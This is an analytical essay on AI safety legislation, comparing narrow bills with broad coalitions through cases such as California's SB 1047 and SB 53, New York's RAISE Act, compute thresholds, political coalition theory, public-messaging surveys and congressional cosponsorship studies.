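# Narrow Scope or Broad Coalition: What Has Got AI Safety Bills Passed and Kept Them in Force

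## What counts as a narrow bill, a broad coalition and a lasting law

AI safety laws place duties on companies that build or use artificial intelligence, to prevent harm. Some deal with the risk of mass casualties from the most capable general-purpose models, while others deal with biased hiring software, faked videos or chatbots. California, New York, Colorado and the European Union have enacted such laws, but most other proposals have failed. Some people who want more of these laws would narrow a bill until few people object to it, while others would recruit allies until they outnumber the opponents.

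A "narrow" bill is hard to define. In 2024 the California legislature approved Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a bill on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their day. It applied only to models that required more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described its target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the bill's sponsors, called the developers it covered "a very narrow group", according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

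Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway, objecting that it was too narrow in some ways and too broad in others. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that it covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models", although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. The legal news service JURIST attributed the veto to excessive breadth in its headline, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), but to an "insufficiently broad" bill in the story's first sentence.

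### The three parts of scope

Both complaints can be right, because scope has three parts.

Coverage is which companies, models or uses a bill applies to. Colorado's AI law covers systems according to business sector or application, while SB 1047 went by the size of the model, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out. Subject range is how many different harms or topics a bill deals with. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, noted that Colorado's law concentrates on discrimination by algorithms and that SB 1047 concentrated on grave threats to public safety, so each had a narrow range. The EU AI Act has a wide one, since it covers copyright policy, training-data disclosure and systemic risk. Stringency is how demanding the duties and penalties are for those the bill covers. Late amendments to SB 53, the successor bill that Newsom signed in September 2025, cut the maximum fine from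 $10 million to $1 million, which reduced the bill's stringency but did not itself exempt any developer.

Under this scheme, SB 1047 covered a narrow range of subjects and models, applied to those models however they were used, and imposed severe requirements. The bill's text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, required developers to build in a full shutdown capability, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Raising the compute threshold would have strengthened Newsom's first objection and done little to address the second.

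The parts can also conflict in bargaining. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reviewed SB 53, it printed a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. They objected that the bill left out small developers of powerful models and that its fines were too high, so they were asking for wider coverage and lower stringency. Their reasons may have been principled or tactical (large firms gain when their smaller rivals carry the same duties), but a further cut in coverage would not have won them over.

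### Coalition breadth

Coalition breadth is the number of different kinds of interest that openly support a bill, such as parties, unions, companies and child-safety groups. It is separate from the vote count. The California Senate approved SB 1047 by 32 to 1 and SB 53 by 37 to 0, but the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53. The two bills differed more in who supported them. Trade associations opposed SB 1047, while unions, children's groups and Anthropic, a developer that the bill would regulate, supported SB 53.

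Breadth also differs from size. SB 53's register of supporters has more than fifty entries, but three begin with the name Encode and many others are AI safety groups. In *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, Pereira, Preti and colleagues (2026) likewise measure how many legislators sign a bill separately from how the signatories divide by party. The kinds of supporter matter because, as Junk (2019) argues in *When Diversity Works*, business associations and campaign groups that join forces can signal to policymakers that opposed interests have found a consensus.

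Public registers of groups' positions are the easiest way to measure breadth, but they lag behind the bill's text. SB 53's last big amendments were printed only days before its September hearing. Committee staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions, so a group listed as a supporter may have endorsed an earlier version of the bill.

### Passage and lasting effect

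A bill counts as passed once it is enacted, with a governor's or president's signature where the law requires one. SB 1047 cleared both chambers but did not pass in this sense.

Lasting effect is a separate question, judged by whether the law takes effect on its original date, whether it survives court challenges and attempts to repeal or delay it, whether officials enforce it, and whether other jurisdictions copy it.

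A measure can do well on one test and badly on another. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A later administration revoked it, so it failed the test of survival, but it did well on copying because both California bills used the same threshold. Its revocation is weak evidence about survival, since an executive order is easier to undo than a statute. A law can also fail on enforcement, staying in force but changing very little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, describes an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. Researchers found what they called null compliance on a wide scale.

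None of the four tests measures whether a law makes anyone safer. That would be hard to measure for frontier laws. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One would expect a year to pass without such an incident whether or not the law was in force.

### Where a bill can die or change

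Most bills die early. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) gives a base rate for the United States of 14 enactments among 558 bills, or 2.5 percent. In Congress the committee stage does most of the damage: *Prioritized Interests* (2019), an article in *The Journal of Politics*, calls it "the first and most drastic winnowing point" for most legislation. Committees also rewrite what they let through, and not always downwards. In June 2024 the California committee proposed amendments that strengthened SB 1047, among them the removal of an exemption and a new audit requirement. A year later the same Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection moved SB 53 in both directions. It added a revenue floor of $100 million to spare startups, and it also added a duty on developers to disclose whether they can still shut down a model under their control. (SB 1047 would have required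 them to have that ability.)

A bill that leaves committee goes to the floor, where the whole chamber debates, amends and votes on it. In a legislature with two chambers, both must agree on one text. The governor can then usually only sign or veto the bill. In New York, the governor can also agree to sign on condition that legislators later enact specified changes, known as a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how this happened with the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI bill. Legislators approved the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December with changes that brought it close to California's law, so the June text never took effect in its original form.

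The European Union also rewrites proposed laws late in the process. The Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) each settle a position. Negotiators from all three then work out the final wording in private talks called trilogues. Outsiders can compare the texts from before and after the talks, but they have to infer who traded what.

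A law can still lose its force after it is enacted. Courts can suspend it or strike it down. In the United States, for instance, a company may argue that a duty to publish reports compels speech and so breaches the First Amendment. A higher level of government can also displace the law of a lower one, which lawyers call preemption. States fear that Congress will preempt their laws, and they also preempt local ones. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from regulating frontier models, and the committee listed that clause among the changes that answered opponents' concerns.

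### Training compute and the 10^26 line

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers as it processes data. Each adjustment takes additions and multiplications, and training compute is the total number of these operations. The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. SB 1047 also placed duties on the operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical peak, would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below that peak and take longer.

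A compute threshold is a rule that attaches legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists the main alternatives: the developer's size, the model's results on tests of dangerous abilities, and its number of users. Test results and user numbers reflect risk more directly, but test results aren't available until training ends, or user numbers until release. A duty that applies before training has to rest on something the developer already knows, and developers can estimate compute in advance, if only to draw up a budget. Methods for measuring compute are also fairly settled, and data centre owners may be able to check a developer's figure.

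The threshold of 10^26 operations is arbitrary, but it caught on through repetition. By July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described it as a standard, attractive in part because only a few companies could manage a training run that large, and only once or twice a year. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower and presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one usable for many different tasks) above it poses systemic risk.

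| Measure | Training compute above | Added money test | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None | Revoked |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk presumption | 10^25 | None | In force |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed, 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | Signed, 2025 |

Compute is a rough proxy, and the California group advised using it, if at all, as an easy first filter. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. They can also use more compute when the model runs, by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in one design but only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference when it runs. Neither the American nor the European threshold would cover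 the second model.

Growth in computing, however, brings more models under a law with a fixed compute threshold, even if legislators never amend it. The first model in the research group Epoch AI's records to exceed 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, five months after Newsom's veto. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030, though its slow and fast scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528. A minimum-cost test can slow this growth in coverage, because a training run of 10^26 operations gets cheaper every year and may fall below $100 million. A claim that a compute-based law is narrow should therefore specify a date.

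### Why the two strategies are hard to tell apart

The two strategies are hard to judge separately, mainly because narrowing a bill often wins it supporters. Anthropic's letter in favour of SB 53 praised the bill for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". By the company's own account, the looser requirements helped win its support. Newsom may have signed because the bill imposed lighter duties or because a regulated company had endorsed them, and comparing the two bills can't show which. Other circumstances had also changed. Newsom had by then commissioned an expert report, and the committee presented SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations.

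The usual statistical remedy is to compare bills with equally broad coalitions but different scope. If narrowing a bill works partly by attracting allies, though, this comparison leaves out that part of the effect and makes narrowing look weaker than it is. A coalition can also affect scope, because allies may ask for clauses of their own that add to the subjects a bill covers.

The choice of cases can also mislead. Most of the bills that get studied are famous, either because they passed or because their failure drew attention. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 400 of the 558 bills above were narrow and 158 were broad, and that both kinds passed at a rate of 2.5 percent. That would produce ten narrow laws and about four broad ones. Someone who looked only at those fourteen laws would conclude that narrowness helps bills pass, even though it made no difference in this example.

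Only enacted laws can have a lasting effect, and a sweeping bill that passes probably had more support than a modest bill needs. Wide scope and strong support will therefore tend to occur together among enacted laws, even if they do not among bills in general. If sweeping laws last longer, the reason may be their stronger support rather than their scope.

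## The arguments for narrowing bills and for widening coalitions

The theories behind the two strategies predate AI policy. Some are about how a bill wins a vote, and others are about how a law survives afterwards.

### Who gains when a fight grows

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that the number of people drawn into a conflict usually decides who wins it. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight with a crowd looking on. The crowd is far stronger than either fighter, so the result depends on how many bystanders join in and on whose side. The side that is losing a private fight therefore has a reason to make it public, and the side that is winning has a reason to keep it private. (Schattschneider called the number of people involved the "scope of conflict", which is a different thing from the scope of a bill.)

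On this view, people who want AI laws and face richer opponents should widen the conflict. Leading the Future, a network of political spending committees backed by investors and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Money like that buys lobbyists and advertising, and it probably works best on technical questions that few voters follow. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder new to the field, argues that votes beat money once a fight draws more public attention.

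Schattschneider also saw a danger in this, because newcomers bring their own quarrels, and a new dispute can split people who were allies in the old one. A campaign that recruits unions by promising to protect jobs may lose a pro-business legislator who would have voted for safety tests.

### Why winners may want few partners

William Riker gave nearly the opposite advice in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He modelled politics as a game in which the winners gain exactly what the losers lose. If three equal partners are enough to win a prize worth 60, each gets 20. If they admit two more, each gets only 12. Members of a winning coalition should therefore shed partners until it is only just big enough to win. He called this the size principle, but allowed that people who aren't sure how others will vote recruit a few extra partners as insurance.

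AI safety fits this model imperfectly. Preventing a disaster protects everyone, so the main prize doesn't shrink as more people share it. But a sponsor can make only so many concessions, and each ally may ask for a clause that loses votes elsewhere. Riker's coalition also has to win only once, while an American bill usually has to get through two chambers and past a governor or president, so the smallest coalition that can win is larger than a single vote count suggests.

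Sponsors can build a larger coalition by trading provisions, a practice political scientists call logrolling. An omnibus bill, which puts many separate measures to a single vote, makes the trade easy to enforce. Suppose a third of the legislators badly want rules on frontier models, a different third badly want child-safety rules, and everyone mildly dislikes the measures they did not ask for. Each measure would fail on its own with a third of the votes, but a bill combining them would pass with two thirds, because both groups would accept a measure they mildly dislike to get the one they badly want.

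Such a trade also harms the people outside it. Riker and Steven Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that a series of trades, each good for the legislators who make it, can leave every legislator worse off than if no one had traded. Most US state constitutions also restrict a bill to one subject, so state sponsors have less room than members of Congress to bundle unrelated measures.

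### What keeps a reform alive

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several major American reforms through the years after they passed. Wide support at the start did not protect them all. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, had backing from both parties. But its benefits were spread thinly over millions of taxpayers, and no organised group had much reason to defend it. Later Congresses put many tax breaks back.

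Airline deregulation, which Congress enacted in 1978, lasted much better. Airlines rebuilt their routes around hub airports, and new low-cost carriers entered the market. By the time anyone proposed going back, many firms had invested in the new system. Patashnik concluded that reforms tend to last when they break up the old alliances and lead groups to invest in the new arrangement.

For an AI law, this means that who supported it at signing matters less than who would lose from its repeal. A duty to hire outside auditors gives auditing firms a business to protect. A duty to publish a safety plan gives fewer groups a reason to defend the law, although companies that have already complied may prefer a familiar rule to an unknown one. A union that endorses a frontier AI bill as a favour to an ally, and gains nothing from the law itself, has little reason to defend it later.

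### A worked example with 100 votes

The numbers in this example are invented. A legislature has 100 seats, and a bill needs 51 votes. A core bill that makes developers of frontier models publish safety plans would get 52. The sponsor can also include any of three optional provisions:

- yearly outside audits, which win 3 votes and lose 9;
- child-safety rules for chatbots, which win 8 and lose 3;
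- a duty to warn workers before AI replaces them, which wins 7 and loses 6.

To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that no legislator changes sides over more than one provision, so that the effects add up.

The sponsor starts with the core bill plus audits, which gets 52 + 3 − 9 = 46 votes, five short of the 51 needed. Dropping the audits regains nine votes and loses three, so the bill passes with 52. Keeping the audits and adding child safety gains eight votes and loses three, a net gain of five, and the bill also passes, with 51. Adding the worker warning instead gains only one vote, and the bill fails with 47.

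Dropping a provision gains more votes than adding another when the existing provision loses the bill more votes, on net, than the new one would bring. Here dropping audits gains a net six votes, and adding child safety gains five. The sponsor may still prefer to add child safety, because that gets the audits into law. Dropping the audits makes the bill less strict, while adding child safety widens the range of subjects it covers without changing how strict it is towards frontier developers.

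This reasoning can fail when the governor has a veto. Many legislatures need two thirds of the votes to override one, which here means 67, and no combination gets more than 58.

| Optional provisions included | Votes | If the governor rejects any bill with audits | If the governor insists on child safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | Enacted | Vetoed |
| Audits | 46 | Fails | Fails |
| Child safety | 57 | Enacted | Enacted |
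| Worker warning | 53 | Enacted | Vetoed |
| Audits and child safety | 51 | Vetoed | Enacted |
| Audits and worker warning | 47 | Fails | Fails |
| Child safety and worker warning | 58 | Enacted | Enacted |
| All three | 52 | Vetoed | Enacted |

If the governor rejects audits, the sponsor has to drop them unless new allies bring the total to 67 votes. If the governor insists on child safety, the core bill fails despite its majority, and the sponsor has to widen it to include child safety. The sponsor needs to learn what the governor wants before choosing a strategy, and can't learn that from the vote count.

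The bill with all three provisions gets 52 votes, the same as the core bill, but 18 of its supporters do not support the core bill. If votes were certain, Riker's principle would count against the 57-vote bill because it has six more supporters than it needs. But the surplus is useful if five supporters might defect.

In practice, the effects of separate provisions on the vote rarely add up so simply. Employers who had ignored a bill on frontier models might lobby against all of it once it included the worker warning. If the bill lost four more votes as a result, the version with all three provisions would fall to 48 and fail. Publicity about child safety could have the opposite effect and win over legislators who had taken no interest in the bill.

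### The case for a narrow focus

Many people whose main concern is catastrophic risk worry about what allies would do to their cause. They call one version of this problem a "conflationary alliance", which Critch (2023), in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, described as an alliance that grows because its members use the same word for different things. Critch recalled asking roughly thirty people what they meant by consciousness, and listed seventeen different answers. Nearly all the people asked thought consciousness was valuable, and most were surprised to hear what others meant by it. Such an alliance tends to resist clear definitions because they would break it into factions.

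Critch's post is about consciousness. It mentions "safety" only in passing, as another term that people might be conflating, and makes no argument about legislation. Others have since applied its point about conflation to AI politics. One person may take "AI safety" to mean preventing human extinction, and another may take it to mean protecting teenagers from chatbots. They can campaign together under that name, but a bill has to define its terms, and they may then find that they disagree. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* says that factions with smaller concerns have already taken over the name. It also says that people who fear extinction are divided about these newcomers, with some denouncing them as Luddites and others favouring alliances of convenience.

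Critch's problem arises when the members of a broad coalition haven't noticed that they disagree. It doesn't arise when, for example, a union and a safety group know they want different things and openly trade support, which is known as logrolling.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, made a more political case in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. He argued that safety advocates had relied on being the first experts to brief politicians about AI, and that this advantage was gone. Voters tell pollsters they favour safety rules, but they don't rank them among their priorities. Neither US party had adopted the cause, although Republicans already associated it with Democrats. Quiet deals between the parties work best for policies that require little political capital, and Leicht thought safety rules had come to require a lot.

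Leicht also warned against what he called "politically poisoned wins", such as broad state AI bills, another fight like the one over SB 1047, or alliances with workers threatened by automation and with environmentalists opposed to data centres. He argued that safety advocates would be blamed for every unpopular clause their allies wrote, and suggested that they might even distance themselves from such bills. He opposed relabelling "safety" as "security" unless the policies changed too.

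Some of this is now out of date, because Leicht wrote before SB 53 became law. Newsom signed that bill in September 2025, after a second round of the fight in California. Its passage weakens the case for avoiding such fights, though they may still have lost the movement goodwill elsewhere. AI also no longer looks like a minor issue to voters. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) describes it as "rising in salience faster than any other issue".

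By mid-2026 Leicht had a different worry. *The Flood* describes the alliance that defeated a proposed federal ban on state AI laws as "almost impossibly broad", with members from the Democratic mainstream to the populist right. They could agree on what to block but on much less that they wanted to enact, and most of them, including unions and child-safety groups, would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow safety rules. A coalition's success in blocking a bill is weak evidence that it can pass one, because passing a bill requires agreement on a text and not just a shared objection.

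Leicht's remedy was several separate safety organisations, each able to speak to a different political camp, because a single cluster of groups is easy to identify and attack. He pointed to a Democratic primary in New York in which Alex Bores, the legislator behind the RAISE Act, lost despite $19 million of spending in his support. He also gave the opposing argument, that donors should concentrate their money on one broad coalition because Democrats will lead on regulation and no Democrat can build a majority against labour and child-safety groups. He took this seriously but thought it overstated what extra money can do in a contested election. In *A Coalition For The Future*, he had proposed a deal with different partners, in which "accelerationists", who want AI to advance quickly, would accept federal safety rules in return for preemption.

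Andy Masley, a writer known for disputing claims about AI's environmental harm, objects to the campaign against data centres. He is very worried about advanced AI but suspects that the campaign is neutral or somewhat harmful for safety. When one poll asked opponents of data centres an open-ended question about their reasons, very few gave one related to AI safety. Blocked projects often move to another county. Masley cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, that a one-year state ban would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours, even if nobody built the blocked centres elsewhere.

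Masley's larger fear is that a ban would use up the public's demand for action. A politician who has supported a ban has already done something about AI, so whoever then proposes rules for frontier models is asking for a second AI bill. Masley is unsure about this, and the public may well want both.

### The case for a wider movement

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks a small movement cannot win. He told Transformer that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups that already have power. He argued that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. He believes the problems with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres all arise because a few investors and executives have great power and no guardrails.

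John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly concerned about extinction but favours taking "side roads", recruiting people through their other worries about AI. He gives the example of a family in Ohio, all of whom he would recruit. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, complains that the field won't try such outreach without proof that it works, which nobody can get until somebody tries it.

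Leicht replies that a movement that takes on every grievance becomes an "omnicause" and drops extinction risk when the bargaining starts. Transformer answers that extinction already comes last among the public's concerns about AI, so it may need a coalition to get into a bill at all. Leicht also fears that the field would lose its credibility with experts if a popular movement were badly run. Sherman's career gives that fear some support. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of his podcast remarks about burning down AI labs. He said he regretted the language.

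The size of protests gives rough support to the wider strategy. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. The essay contrasts this with more than 800 American community groups that oppose data centres, and with a small-town petition in Pennsylvania that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a project. The comparison is loose, since a town can refuse a building but cannot regulate a frontier model. A member of Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that campaigns against particular AI harms had stayed local and separate, whereas the climate movement had joined scattered concerns into one demand.

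*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also suggests a middle course, in which campaigners begin with one concrete harm and let the law grow. Its main example is the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager. A coroner found that online content had contributed to her death, and the campaign that followed helped to produce the Online Safety Act, to which ministers have kept adding offences. The author hopes that rules on testing and incident reporting, won on behalf of children, could likewise grow to cover frontier models, but calls this the least proven part of the argument.

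### Which concerns recruit the public

The wider strategy assumes that everyday harms move people more than catastrophe does. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed American test of this for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper that openly argues for mobilising the public. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people to find out which of 18 messages, three on each of six themes, would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, so each person saw a given message about three times on average.

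Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did very well. Existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, scored lowest overall, although it came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The method only ranks messages against one another, so even the highest-scoring ones might move few people to act. Each theme was also represented by only three messages, so one weak message could distort its score. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and an awkward line about extinction could have done the same for existential risk. Focus groups also raised a doubt about the jobs theme. People cared about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

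Trippenbach and colleagues also report a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent of respondents worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs, but respondents ranked AI itself below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem.

Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that participants read about AI harms, and the researchers then scored each harm by how willing people were to act on it. Environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, though signing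 takes little effort.

Extinction came last in both tests, but jobs came first in America and did only moderately well in Britain. The environmental theme that came first in Britain was not tested in America. The issues that worry people most may also differ from those they are most willing to act on. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found the most concern about AI-enabled warfare. A campaign that relied on any one of these rankings could choose its allies badly.

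The reason for extinction's low score is also open to dispute. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical and set in the future, while the others came from real news reports. If an identifiable victim matters more than whether the harm has already happened, advocates could keep their subject and present it through such a victim.

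Another objection is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the summary in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reading headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms. This suggests that one movement can include both concerns. It doesn't address Masley's opposite fear, that action on a present harm will use up the demand for frontier rules.

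Surveys of the public also leave out legislators, who may respond to different arguments. ControlAI, a British campaign group with three full-time staff, used arguments about extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Britain's AI bill nevertheless remained stalled.

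## Statistical studies of which bills pass and which laws last

The parliamentarians who backed ControlAI's campaign did so in public statements, but members of the US Congress leave a fuller record because they can cosponsor one another's bills. Political scientists have used these records, and lists of lobby groups' positions, to study which bills advance. A smaller group has tracked laws after enactment. Very little of this work is about AI, and it measures support for bills much better than their scope.

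### Coalition size in Congress

Pereira and colleagues published the longest of these studies in 2026. It covers both chambers of Congress from 1973 to 2025 and treats each bill's sponsor and cosponsors as one group. The groups range from a single sponsor to more than four hundred members of the House.

To measure how partisan a group was, they compared its cosponsors with a random draw of the same size from the same chamber. A bill's score is the probability that a random draw would contain fewer Democrats than the bill did, minus the probability that it would contain more. A score of zero means that the parties are mixed as they would be by chance. A score near +1 means far more Democrats than chance would give, and a score near −1 far fewer. The averages for the House were:

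| Group size, including the sponsor | Democratic sponsors | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 5–7 | +0.47 | −0.43 |
| 13–22 | +0.72 | −0.50 |
| 41–72 | +0.84 | −0.47 |
| 239–433 | +0.48 | −0.25 |

The smallest groups of cosponsors were the most bipartisan, and groups of a few dozen were usually the most partisan. The method exaggerates the difference, because small groups can't reach extreme scores. If half the chamber is Democratic, a bill whose only cosponsor is a Democrat scores 0.5, since half of all random draws would also pick a Democrat. For groups of two to four under Democratic sponsors, the highest possible average was 0.58. Most of the difference is still real, because those groups averaged less than a quarter of their maximum, while groups of 41 to 72 averaged 84 percent of theirs.

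As Congress polarised, small groups of cosponsors kept their share of members from the other party, while mid-size groups lost much of theirs. The largest groups are mixed partly because a group that covers most of the House has to include both parties. Two or three cosponsors from both parties are therefore weak evidence that an AI bill has broad support. A bill with forty cosponsors balanced between the parties is more unusual.

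In a supplement, Pereira and colleagues pooled all 26 Congresses and calculated, for each group size, the shares of bills that passed their first chamber, passed both chambers and became law. In both the House and the Senate, bills with larger groups were more likely to pass their first chamber. The supplement shows the rates only as smoothed curves. Pereira and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, do not claim that group size causes passage, and leave a detailed study of enactment to later work. They did not look at what the bills would do.

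### Why popular bills may only seem to pass because of their support

Legislators can cosponsor a bill until its chamber passes it, and Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman (2022) point out in *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* that bills attract more cosponsors as they advance. The number of cosponsors would therefore correlate with success even if no cosponsor had ever changed a vote.

Timing has a similar effect. Pereira and colleagues found that most bills with large groups of cosponsors were introduced early in a two-year Congress. An early bill has more time to gain cosponsors and to get through committee.

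Symbolic measures distort the figures too. The dataset counts resolutions alongside bills, and some resolutions need the approval of only one chamber and have no legal force. Commemorations, history, animals and the arts are among the subjects with the largest typical groups. To take an invented example, if 3 percent of substantive bills and 50 percent of commemorative ones passed, whatever the size of their groups, measures with larger groups would still tend to pass more often.

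| | Small groups | Large groups |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive bills | 27 of 900 pass | 3 of 100 pass |
| Commemorative bills | 10 of 20 pass | 90 of 180 pass |
| All bills | 37 of 920 (4 percent) | 93 of 280 (33 percent) |

Large groups appear to do eight times as well, although group size makes no difference within either kind of bill. Real data are less extreme. The most common subjects among House groups of 20 or more are health, international affairs and taxation, so symbolic bills can explain only part of the pattern.

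Legislators also introduce some bills that have little chance of passing. On a single day in March 2023, during a dispute over the federal debt limit, Representative Andy Biggs and five colleagues introduced more than 500 bills to cut spending. A batch like that can lower the passage rate for bills with six sponsors, even if the number of sponsors has no effect on whether a bill passes.

### Support from the other party

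To avoid the problem of counting, Harbridge-Yong and colleagues used proportions. For each member of Congress from 1973 to 2016, they calculated the opposing party's share of the cosponsors on each of the member's bills, then averaged those shares. One representative had two bills with cosponsors. Democrats were two of the five cosponsors on the first and two of the three on the second, so his average was (0.4 + 0.667) ÷ 2 = 0.533.

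They compared this share with a score for how far each member's bills got, from introduction to enactment. The average member scores 1.0. The data included about 9,000 observations for the House and 2,200 for the Senate, each covering one member in one Congress. The main analysis compared members with themselves in other years, so the results can't be explained by some people simply being both likeable and effective. It also controlled for seniority, committee posts, ideology and majority status.

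The effect was modest. An increase of one standard deviation (about 19 percentage points) in the share of opposing-party cosponsors was associated with a score 0.08 higher in the House and 0.06 higher in the Senate, or 6 to 8 percent of the average score. The benefit did not shrink as the parties polarised, and it held for both major and minor laws. Cosponsoring the other party's bills did not help directly, but members who did so attracted more support from that party for their own bills.

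The benefit also has a limit, since House members did best with about half their cosponsors from each party. If *x* is the share of cosponsors from the opposing party, the estimated House score changes with *x* as 1.828*x* − 1.844*x*², which peaks at *x* = 1.828 ÷ (2 × 1.844), or about 0.50. Most members had a far smaller share. Starting from the average, a fall of one standard deviation went with a 22 percent drop in the House score, while a rise of the same size went with a gain of only 8 percent.

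Dobson (2025), in *The Bipartisan Path Revisited*, repeated the test on 401,720 bills in 43 state legislatures from 2009 to 2018 and found a weaker link in the same direction. Moving from no opposing-party cosponsors to only opposing-party cosponsors was associated with a rise of 0.16 points, compared with 0.43 in the US House. Without the control variables, the link was not statistically significant. The best share of opposing-party cosponsors was about 45 percent, slightly lower than in the House. Dobson also found modest evidence that support from the other party helps less where the majority is very secure. California's legislature has such a majority, so Republican votes for SB 53 may have mattered less than they would have in a closely divided chamber.

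Both studies track legislators rather than individual bills. They can show that a member had a more successful term when more of the other party cosponsored the member's bills, but not that any particular bill passed for that reason. They also don't show how the member won those cosponsors. Harbridge-Yong and colleagues remark that working with the other party often removes the parts of a proposal it finds most onerous. If so, the bipartisan support was partly a result of narrowing the bill first. Comparing the same member across terms doesn't solve this, because a member can write milder bills in one term than in another.

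### Diverse lobbying coalitions

In *Prioritized Interests*, the political scientist Geoffrey Lorenz studied the lobby groups for and against more than 4,700 bills in Congress between 2005 and 2014, and whether a committee took up each bill for amendment or sent it to the floor. Committees favoured bills whose supporters came from many industries and causes, he explains in *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, a summary for the blog LegBranch. Other things being equal, bills with large coalitions did worse than bills with small ones, and the link between campaign contributions and committee action was indistinguishable from zero.

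Lorenz thinks committee chairs have little time and use the diversity of a bill's coalition as a cue, because a bill that appeals to many interests is more likely to survive the later stages. The cue should be more useful when different parties control the chambers or the presidency, and diverse coalitions did have more influence in those years. Lorenz calls the effect substantial but gives no figure for it in the summary.

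Lorenz's findings suggest that having a union or a children's charity among SB 53's supporters helped the bill more than another AI safety group would have, at least in committee.

Other evidence suggests that the number of groups endorsing a bill also helps. In *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) cite a study of nearly 100,000 letters in which members of Congress asked colleagues for support. Bills were more likely to pass when the letters listed more endorsements from interest groups. That study looked at passage, while Lorenz looked at committee action, which may explain some of the disagreement.

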